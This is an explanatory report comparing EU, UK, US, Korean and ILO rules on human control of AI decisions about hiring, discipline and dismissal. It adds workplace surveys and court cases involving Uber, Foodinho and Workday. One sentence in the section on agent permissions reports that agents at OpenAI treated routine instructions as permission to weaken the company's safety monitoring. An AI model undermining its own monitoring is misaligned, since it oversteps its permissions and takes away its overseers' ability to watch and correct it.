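The AI Act lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers, and Italy has done so. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026) describes a decree of 7 October 2026 under which a natural person must always intervene in final decisions on hiring, disciplinary measures, performance evaluations and dismissals. Workers can't waive this by consenting, which removes the GDPR's exception for consent. A dismissal that breaks the rule is invalid, which helps the warehouse worker whose notice takes effect on Friday unless someone cancels it far more than a fine on his employer would. Another decree, from September, makes it a crime for an employer to intentionally omit the required oversight of high-risk personnel systems if this endangers life or public safety.

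But the October decree also specifies that searching for and selecting candidates doesn't count as a final decision, even if it excludes someone from the later stages. The decree would therefore not protect the 380 applicants. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, which was meant to keep the decisive step covered by the law even when a later step is formally the decision. The GDPR still applies in Italy, so a rejected applicant could rely on Article 22 directly, and an Italian court would have to decide how the article and the decree fit together.

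### Platform workers

The strictest EU rules on human control protect people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers, drivers and online tutors. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 divides decisions about these people into two groups.

Under the directive, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's contract or account, or take any other decision that harms them as much. The Commission's draft examples for the AI Act include a tutoring platform whose software suspends a tutor for a month if her score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later closes her account permanently. This system is high-risk under the AI Act, but the platform could keep using it with proper oversight, whereas the directive requires a person to make the decision to suspend her.

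Platforms may let software take or support other decisions, such as those on pay or the allocation of jobs. The worker can demand an explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person. She can also request a review, and the platform must give her a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her. The review may come too late to matter for a single badly paid delivery, but it is a good deal more than the AI Act gives her.

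The directive also requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their systems, with the authority to override automated decisions. Unlike Article 26, it protects these people against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. An overseer who reverses thirty suspensions in a month therefore has some defence if her boss objects. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect the people who work for them, with the participation of workers' representatives.

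Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive is addressed to governments, so until a country has passed its own law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice. Both remedies are slow, so for now a courier's protection in practice depends on where she works.

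### A law for all workers?

A warehouse worker managed by software has weaker rights than a courier managed in much the same way by an app. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workers, including self-employed people who work alone. Under Parliament's proposal, a human would have to make every decision to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract, change pay or impose discipline. Employers would have to inform and consult workers about algorithmic management systems, and could not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations.

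The table compares this request with the existing rules, using the four levels of control.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Minimum human control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Any use of high-risk AI in hiring and managing workers | AI decides, a human can intervene |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on high-risk AI | None, only an explanation afterwards |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person | Human decides with AI advice |
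| GDPR, Article 22, if necessary for a contract or with consent | The same | AI decides, a human intervenes on request |
| Platform Work Directive, most serious decisions | Suspending or ending an account or contract | Human decides with AI advice |
| Platform Work Directive, other decisions | Pay, allocation of jobs | AI decides, a human reviews on request |
| Parliament's request | Hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay, discipline | Human decides with AI advice |

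No rule in the table keeps AI out of a decision altogether, though many of the Swiss respondents wanted no AI involved in choosing whom to interview.

Only the Commission can propose EU laws. If it turns down a request from Parliament, it has to give its reasons. The Commission had already begun consulting unions and employers earlier that month on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics, and it scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. The EU treaties require two rounds of consultation with unions and employers before the Commission proposes a law on working conditions, and they let the two sides negotiate an agreement instead.

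Unions and employers disagree about whether the EU needs a new law on AI at work. In *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) cites the Eurobarometer survey, in which 74% of respondents supported a ban on fully automated decisions, and calls for a directive that respects the "human in control principle". ETUC regards the AI Act as an important first step that lacks specific protections for workers. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, opposes a new law, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing rules on consulting staff already cover the subject and that more rules would add costs and confusion.

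The employers are right that a lot of law already exists and that much of it is untested. Waiting to see how the AI Act's oversight duties work before adding to them would be reasonable if the employers' side hadn't also wanted those duties postponed. Waiting also won't close a gap in the existing rules. The AI Act covers only AI, and Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec point out that a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience isn't AI. The GDPR covers the spreadsheet, but it stops applying once a person is properly involved, and it has nothing comparable to the platform rules on protecting overseers. A general directive could fill that gap.

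A rule that "a human must take every hiring decision" would do less for the 380 applicants than it seems. If it covers only the choice of who gets the job, the recruiter complies by choosing among her top 20, as she does now. The drafters would have to state that rejecting an applicant is a decision too. Employers would then have to pay somebody to read every file, or at least to check samples from the bottom of the list, and avoiding that cost was their main reason for buying the tool.

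## Rules outside the EU, standards and union contracts

The United Kingdom kept the EU's privacy law after Brexit, so a British employer that wanted software to reject job applicants faced much the same ban as a German one until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

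### The United Kingdom

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the person involved should have the authority and discretion to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. They must do this for every decision, before the employer applies it. Spot checks don't count, so if a manager checks only one dismissal in ten, the other nine are solely automated.

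The ICO gives two examples from work. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which is meaningful involvement. In the second, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets his pay for each shift without anyone reviewing it, which is a solely automated decision.

The guidance is less clear about fixed rules. If a person sets a simple rule in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO considers that the person made the decision and the system only applies it. The logistics company could therefore probably reject everyone without a driving licence. The argument seems weaker for a warehouse rule that dismisses anyone below target for six weeks. The ICO also says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement in its later decisions, and a dismissal that depends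 on an assessment of someone's performance looks much more like a decision about that person than accepting a card does.

The ICO has compared this definition with what employers do. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator spoke to thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The evidence suggested that the tools did more than that. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrated on the candidates marked green and glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. By that standard, much as under the SCHUFA ruling in the EU, the logistics company's software made the decisions on the 380 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened.

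In the EU, the company would then need one of the GDPR's exceptions. In Britain, it can either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or let the software decide and provide the four safeguards set out in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The safeguards require the company to give the applicant information about the decision and let her comment on it, get a human to review it, and contest it. The ICO calls this review "human intervention" to distinguish it from human involvement before a decision. The reviewer must consider any new evidence she provides.

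The UK defines human involvement strictly but mostly lets employers do without it. Employers have one month to respond to a request for human review, and two more if the request is complex. An applicant might win her review after someone else has started the job, and a worker dismissed automatically might go several weeks without pay before anyone reads his file.

Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An employer that uses it in a solely automated decision needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. A dismissal score that included the reasons for sick leave would be hard to justify under these conditions.

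The law is in force, but the ICO's guidance on how to interpret it was published as a draft on 31 March 2026. In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the final guidance was due over the summer and that a statutory code of practice would not take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which is not required for ordinary guidance.

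The ICO is also considering AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a call for evidence that opened in October. In it, the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and mentions human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging practice. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner. That would suit the clerk whose agent updates customer records if the owner can change the agent's permissions. If the clerk is the owner and can't change them, she would be blamed for settings somebody else chose.

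### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy agency has written a definition close to the British one. As quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, it requires a human reviewer to know how to interpret and use the technology's output, to review and analyse the output "and any other information that is relevant", and to have the authority to make or change the decision. The second requirement is demanding, because a manager who reads the picking score carefully but ignores the rota showing that the man was in the heavy bay hasn't met it.

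As in Britain, an employer that meets the definition avoids the rules on automated decisions, because those rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Other employers covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must comply from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, they must tell workers and applicants before using the technology, explain its results on request, and let people opt out. Fines are up to $2,633 for a violation and $7,988 for an intentional one.

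An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer it for software that only assesses whether to hire someone, or only allocates work or sets pay, as long as the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The second exception doesn't cover dismissal, so a worker dismissed by software can expect either an opt-out or a human appeal. The 380 rejected applicants might get a notice and an explanation without any human reviewing their case.

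The second set of rules is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), declared victory. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Further duties apply when they rely on one "primarily".

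National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) sets out those duties. A person must corroborate the decision, using the information behind the output or other support such as personnel records or witness interviews. If they can't, or if they find the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee a written notice stating that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and naming someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data.

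This requires human involvement in each of these dismissals, which neither the AI Act nor British law does. It may not help the slow picker, though, because his manager may choose either source, as National Law Review describes the law. She could open the picking log, see that he was below target for six weeks, and consider the output corroborated. If she interviewed the shift leader instead, she would learn about the heavy bay and would have to discard the output as misleading. The Review's description doesn't list a right to be heard before dismissal or to appeal afterwards.

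The word "primarily" is another weak point. A manager who says the score was only one of several considerations doesn't have to give evidence for this, and she may believe it herself. Participants in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed the AI's biased recommendations, even though they could have rejected them. The law also doesn't require a good reason for dismissal. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that isn't illegal, so the manager could dismiss the picker without using any software.

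Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, for independent contractors as well as employees. It would also have required employers to give notice before using such a system, and Newsom objected in his veto message that this requirement would reach harmless tools. Unions gave up coverage of most decisions, and Newsom signed the narrower bill. Johnson, who covered the signing for the news site CalMatters in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), judged that the unions had done well overall. From January 2027, a companion law, AB 1883, will ban AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety, giving California its own version of the EU's ban.

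### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reports that the attorney general then confirmed he wouldn't enforce it while new legislation was pending. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

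The replacement drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explain. It keeps a right to human review and defines review more exactly than any of these other laws. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision and the training to review it. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output".

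That last condition concerns what the reviewer does, whereas the AI Act only requires a system to let overseers remain aware of automation bias. The condition will be hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 98 times in 100 may be careless or may be reviewing good software. Employers must keep records for three years, which could help the attorney general tell the difference if the records include what the reviewer read and for how long.

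The law also differs from those in Britain and California in that involving a person in the decision doesn't exempt the employer. It applies whenever an automated output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The recruiter who picks five people from the top 20 is using a covered system, and so is the manager who decides on a dismissal after seeing a score. Routine scheduling isn't covered if it doesn't materially influence things like pay or access to a job.

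An employer must explain a bad outcome to the worker or applicant within 30 days. That person can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores. The picker could have a miscounted shift corrected, but not the conclusion that he is slow. The person can also ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law would have required human review of an appeal where "technically feasible", which it nearly always is. Commercial reasonableness depends on cost, so an employer that rejects 20,000 applicants can more easily justify refusing review than one that rejects 380. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify this.

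The employer also chooses the reviewer, and the definition doesn't exclude the manager who made the original decision. Workers can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of an additional full-time post.

Discrimination claims under other state laws remain possible. In those cases, the act requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the employer according to each one's share, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other. If a vendor's tool was used as intended and materially influenced a rejection, the vendor can't escape its share simply because a recruiter had the final say.

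### The federal government

No US federal law requires a human to decide on hiring or dismissal. Two senators introduced the No Robot Bosses Act in 2023, and members of the House later took it up. The bill would stop employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions and let workers dispute the results with a person, but Congress has not passed it.

President Trump, by contrast, sought a single national policy on AI in an executive order of December 2025. The order singled out the Colorado act, arguing that it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for different groups. That criticism concerned the act's duty on discrimination, which Colorado has since dropped, and has little bearing on human review. An executive order can't override a state law, which takes Congress or a court. The order may have made states more cautious,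 but it hasn't stopped them from legislating on dismissals, as California signed SB 947 nine months later.

### South Korea and the International Labour Organization

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" category includes AI systems for judging people in recruitment, and businesses that provide high-impact AI must have people manage and supervise it. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act doesn't specify whether the supervisor must approve each result. Its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer services based on it, and Korean civil society groups have objected that a company using a recruitment tool on its own applicants may count as a user with no such duties. A separate privacy law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions, including the right to an explanation.

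The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. In June 2025, its conference decided to draw up a convention on platform labour with an accompanying recommendation, and it scheduled adoption for June 2026. The draft would give platform workers a written explanation of automated decisions that affect their work, and human review of serious ones such as suspending an account. The EU's Platform Work Directive is similar but goes further by requiring a human to make the decision to suspend. An ILO convention normally takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it and binds only countries that ratify, so no courier could rely on this one in December 2026.

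### Voluntary frameworks

Companies outside the reach of these laws often follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to define who is responsible for overseeing an AI system, to document and assess how the oversight works, and to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that isn't working as intended. A company would meet much of this by naming a responsible person and having a way to switch the system off. The framework doesn't specify which decisions need a human in the loop, because NIST wrote it for every kind of AI and leaves organisations to decide how much risk they accept.

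ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It differs from the NIST framework mainly in that an outside auditor can certify a company against it. The auditor checks that the company has assessed its AI risks, chosen controls and followed its own procedures. A certificate therefore shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that anyone reads the dismissal files, unless the company has made that one of its procedures. ISO and IEC have also been working on separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105.

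Voluntary frameworks gain force when a law refers to them. Colorado's 2024 act required employers to take the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 into account in their risk management programmes. Its 2026 replacement does not require such programmes, so employers no longer have that incentive to use the frameworks.

### What unions negotiate

The AFL-CIO's AI principles of October 2025 start with collective bargaining and also call for limits on harmful uses of AI at work and for more transparency. The federation can present these principles to legislators, as it did with the protections in its April poll, and its member unions can write them into contracts.

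The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS has for years barred the company from firing an employee based solely on location tracking data, except for dishonesty. This rule does not mention AI, but it applies to much the same situation as the warehouse example. It is narrower than SB 947 because it covers only one kind of data and has an exception, but employees are much better placed to enforce it.

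That is because most union contracts in the United States also require just cause for dismissal and let the union take a dispute to an outside arbitrator. The company has to convince the arbitrator that being below target for six weeks was a good enough reason, and the union can bring the shift leader to explain the heavy bay. The state laws above all leave the review to a person the employer chooses.

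Contracts can also cover AI that workers use themselves. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a clause that bars studios from requiring screenwriters to use AI software. Unlike a right to have someone review a dismissal, this clause gives workers control over the tool.

Few workers have such contracts. Union contracts covered about 11% of US employees, and about 7% of those in the private sector, according to official figures published in early 2026. In most states, a call-centre worker without a union has no legal right to a human decision.

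### Employers' objections

Employers have opposed mandatory review mainly because of its cost. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reports that industry groups put the cost of the vetoed California bill at more than $1 billion. That is about $55 for each of the state's roughly 18 million payroll jobs, which is a lot for a small firm that uses a cheap scheduling app but very little compared with the cost of a wrongful dismissal. The estimate also came from the bill's opponents, and the bill covered almost every employment decision. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so its cost should be much lower. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association also warned that the earlier bill would discourage companies from adopting technology. It might have, but its supporters could find that acceptable for software that fires people.

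A second objection is that rules on human review cover too much. In comments recorded by the California Privacy Protection Agency, one critic complained that the draft privacy rules would cover decisions such as eligibility for routine bonuses, and asked the agency to limit the rules to machine learning systems that make final decisions with significant effects. Leaving out routine bonuses seems reasonable, but limiting the rules to final decisions is harder to defend because it would leave the same gap as Italy's decree.

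Employers can also argue that human review makes decisions worse, as it did in some of the experiments. This argument is stronger against review in hiring than against SB 947, where the check can only block a dismissal, and a dismissal that the manager can't corroborate was already a poor decision.

Reviewing every case uses up the time that the software saves. Britain lets employers keep that saving by reviewing only the decisions people complain about. Colorado does much the same, but doesn't require review if it is too expensive. SB 947 requires employers to review every case, but it applies to dismissals, which are far fewer than rejected applications.

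### The texts compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, using the four levels of control where a text sets one.

| Text | Decisions covered | Minimum human control | Who reviews | Right of appeal to a human | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK privacy law, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | AI decides, a human reviews on request | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes, since 5 February 2026 |
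| California privacy rules, hiring | Hiring without human involvement | None, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate | Nobody | No, on the same condition | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules, dismissal | Dismissal without human involvement | AI decides, a human reviews on request, or the worker can opt out | A person who understands the output and can overturn the decision | Yes, unless the employer offers an opt-out | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 |
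| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based primarily on an automated output | Human decides with AI advice | A person who corroborates the output | None listed, only a contact person | No, from 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal | AI decides, a human reviews on request | A trained person the employer chooses | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No, from 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it |
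| No Robot Bosses Act | Employment decisions | Human decides with AI advice | A person at the employer | Yes | No, a bill in Congress |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including recruitment | Human supervision, level not specified | People the AI business appoints | Not in this act | Yes, but without fines for at least a year |
| ILO draft convention | Serious decisions about platform workers | AI decides, a human reviews | A human being | Yes | No |
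| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI use | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Not required | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any AI use | The organisation decides | The organisation decides; an auditor checks its procedures | Not required | Voluntary |
| Teamsters contract with UPS | Dismissal based on location tracking | Human decides with AI advice | A manager, then the grievance procedure | Yes, through the union | Yes |

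## What happens in workplaces

A law or union contract can require a manager to review a dismissal, but she may still approve it without reading the file. Evidence of what happens in practice comes mostly from surveys in which employees and managers describe their own habits, and from courts and regulators that have examined a few companies after something went wrong.

### How carefully employees check AI output

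*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people, including more than 32,000 workers, in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the study, and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, partly funded it.

The University of Melbourne reported in its announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, that many employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (66%) and make mistakes in their work because of AI (56%). Both figures cover only employees who use AI at work, and they include people who said they rarely did these things. The table shows the answers in more detail.

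| How often employees who use AI at work had... | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| put less effort into their work, knowing they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| made mistakes in their work because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

Of the workers, 27% never used AI at work. If the questions about relying on AI output went to the other 73%, about 48% of all workers (66% of 73%) had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and about 31% (42% of 73%) did so at least sometimes.

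Some unchecked use does little harm, such as letting a chatbot tidy up the minutes of a meeting, but the survey question didn't separate that from relying on an unchecked payroll figure. The 56% includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the true share could be higher. Gillespie and colleagues also suspect that people understated their careless use, even though the survey was anonymous.

About half of the AI users said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it. Employees did this more often if they knew more about AI or if their employers had rules and oversight for it, and less often if they trusted AI more. This doesn't prove that trust makes people careless, but it complicates vendors' promises to close the "trust gap", because staff who trust AI more may be worse at controlling it.

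Company rules didn't prevent misuse. Employees were most likely to say they had misused AI, for example by uploading company information to public tools, where their employer had banned generative AI (67%), and least likely where it had no policy (33%). Some employers may have introduced bans because staff were already doing this. Most AI users (57%) had also hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own, so managers who are supposed to review AI-assisted work may not know which work used AI.

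The same survey asked how humans and AI should share managers' decisions on matters such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. In total, 88% wanted humans to have at least half the say. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, gave humans 75% of the say, while 29% wanted an even split, 14% wanted only humans to decide, and 2% wanted only AI to decide. These answers are consistent with the careless habits, because those habits concern people's own work rather than managers' decisions. But the managers who would have to exercise this control are more likely than other employees to trust AI at work, and greater trust was associated with less checking. The researchers didn't ask how managers review AI recommendations about their staff.

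Among AI users, 43% at least sometimes felt that they couldn't complete their work without AI, and 49% at least sometimes had AI do a task instead of learning to do it themselves. Bainbridge's warning about lost skills applies to both groups.

### Software that manages workers

Software sets the schedules of about a quarter of EU workers, according to the Joint Research Centre's survey. Most workers can tell whether software sets their shifts, but not whether a manager checked the result. According to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), 37% of the more than 70,000 respondents also said that employers used AI and other tools to monitor working hours. The "other tools" presumably include clocking-in terminals. The Commission adds that such technology can increase stress and reduce workers' autonomy, particularly in transport and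 mining.

None of these figures measures human control. If one manager corrects the software's rota every Monday and another never looks at it, both managers' employees could truthfully say that software sets their schedules.

Managers know more about the review, but in the OECD's survey many had doubts about their tools. More than a quarter of managers whose firms used algorithmic management said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and about as many said they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. Most still thought the tools had improved their decisions.

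Many workers wouldn't know that there was a decision involving AI to review. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed employees of organisations that use AI. Half of those in advanced economies and 67% in emerging economies agreed at least somewhat that people are told when AI makes or informs decisions about them. Among employees of organisations that use AI, 42% said it had increased monitoring and surveillance, and 13% said it had reduced them.

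### What agents may do without asking

Programmers adopted AI agents earlier than most other workers, so surveys of them give some idea of how much control people keep once they use agents every day. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and that 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

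The AI Engineering Survey, which the software companies Notion and Vercel ran with the investment firm Amplify Partners in May and June 2026, asked what agents are allowed to do. According to Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, 65% of respondents who used agents let them write data (change a customer's address, for example) with a human in the loop, 25% gave them full autonomy, and 10% let them only read data. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) gives 61%, 24% and 9% because it includes the 5% of respondents who don't use agents.

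Yaron reports that the share of teams using agents that let them write data rose from 52% in 2025 to 89% in 2026. By Notion's figures, about 28% of the teams whose agents can write data (25 out of 90) let them do so without asking anyone.

Yaron asked what permissions agents *typically* have, so a team that lets its agent change test data freely but requires approval for customer records would have had to pick one answer. The respondents are also unusual. About 68% worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people, and 23% were founders or chief technology officers, who can decide for themselves how much risk to take. That may be why 25% allowed full autonomy, while only 11% of the managers and employees in TeamViewer's survey were comfortable with AI actions they hadn't approved.

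Both surveys of programmers covered permissions, but neither measured how carefully people reviewed requests. Suppose an engineer's agent requests approval 100 times a day. Reviewing the requests would take her an hour and forty minutes at a minute each, or about eight minutes at five seconds each. Her team would have a human in the loop either way. Researchers would have to time the approvals or plant a few bad requests to tell the difference.

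Careful approval seems to be a burden. In the AI Engineering Survey, 28% said that the worst effect of AI-assisted development on their organisation was more reviewing, and 27% named the need for heavy supervision among their main frustrations with agents. Most teams (61%) evaluated AI output by manual review or "vibe checks", which means judging by eye whether it seems right. Only 32% ran automated tests before an agent acted. In *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), Amplify Partners calls human approvals and permission limits "fairly primitive guardrails", although they were the two most common ways of controlling agents. Of the respondents, 56% expected agents to be buying things without approval within five years.

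Agents can also interfere with the controls. In October 2026, the ABC News article "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" reported that agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### The reviewers at Uber and Ola

Courts can ask a company what its reviewers did in a particular case. Several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam, where its European business is based. Uber's software had flagged them as suspicious. Uber said a specialist risk team had then investigated, and two team members had to agree before it closed an account. On paper, that is a stronger safeguard than most employees have against being dismissed by a single manager.

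In 2021, the district court accepted that this was real human involvement, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part, because the company hadn't explained their qualifications and knowledge, and nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. The closures therefore counted as automated decisions under the GDPR, and the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber had made those decisions.

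The judges found that Uber couldn't prove its risk team had read the software's suggestions before approving them. The team may have studied every file, but Uber had too little evidence of it. An employer that wants its human review to count would be wise to record what the reviewer looked at and to let the worker speak to the reviewer.

The court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' pay. The company didn't show that any person had taken part in those decisions, so the court treated the deductions as automated.

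### Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. Foodinho's software scored riders and could cut them off from work. In 2021, the authority fined the company €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to get a person to reconsider such a decision.

The second investigation followed the death of a young rider in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in 2022. After his death, the company's system sent him a standard message, which nobody had reviewed, saying that his account had been deactivated. In November 2024, more than three years after the first fine, the authority fined Foodinho €5 million. It again found that riders couldn't obtain human intervention or effectively contest automated decisions.

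The Italian regulator could examine the system Foodinho used for all its riders, about 35,000 people, whereas the Amsterdam court considered only a handful of drivers. The Italian findings are therefore better evidence of how a company normally operated, though they cover only one company.

### Workday's recruiters

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants, the two sides disagree about what human reviewers did, and no court has ruled on this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday. According to the Financial Express article *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived at that hour on a weekend, and Mobley concluded that no person had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

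In September 2026, Mobley and other applicants asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that they cited many quick rejections in the evenings, at night and on weekends as signs of automated decisions. Such timing is suggestive but not conclusive. An employer may reject everyone who lacks a required licence, which takes no AI, and a recruiter may decide in the afternoon and have the system send the emails overnight.

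Their statistical evidence has a similar limit. Duane Morris reports that, according to the applicants, disparities in rejections exceeded 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women. Chance would practically never produce such disparities, but the number of standard deviations depends on how many people applied as well as on the size of the gap. In a hypothetical case with a million applicants in each of two groups and a rejection rate of about 90%, a gap of less than 0.8 percentage points would amount to 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the gap would have to be more than 7 points. The figures also don't show whether software or recruiters caused the disparities.

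Workday, which job applicants are suing for age discrimination, says that people make the hiring decisions. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that customers keep "full control" of hiring and that the tools have human oversight "at their core". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to refuse the applicants' request and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. In its filings, Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions, and says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer choose whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000.

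Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at the nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence however they are screened. Comparing how often each group of employers rejected similar applicants would be much more informative.

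Judge Rita Lin has so far let the case against Workday continue despite the involvement of human recruiters. In July 2024, she allowed claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her warning against "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". In May 2025, she let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) quotes her view that the central issue was whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave it. Under European law, by contrast, the weight an employer gives a score helps determine whether the decision counts as automated. In June 2026, Lin let most of the applicants' newer claims proceed, and Duane Morris reports that she rejected the argument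 that Workday could be liable under California law only if its customers were. She hasn't ruled on whether the software discriminates.

The next hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, the people who joined the age claim could still sue individually (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). The applicants argued in September that the case was too costly and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). An applicant who sued alone would also have to find out whether an AI tool had scored her, which she normally can't see. Experts think there have been few such lawsuits partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI, according to *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a Reuters report translated by Boursorama.

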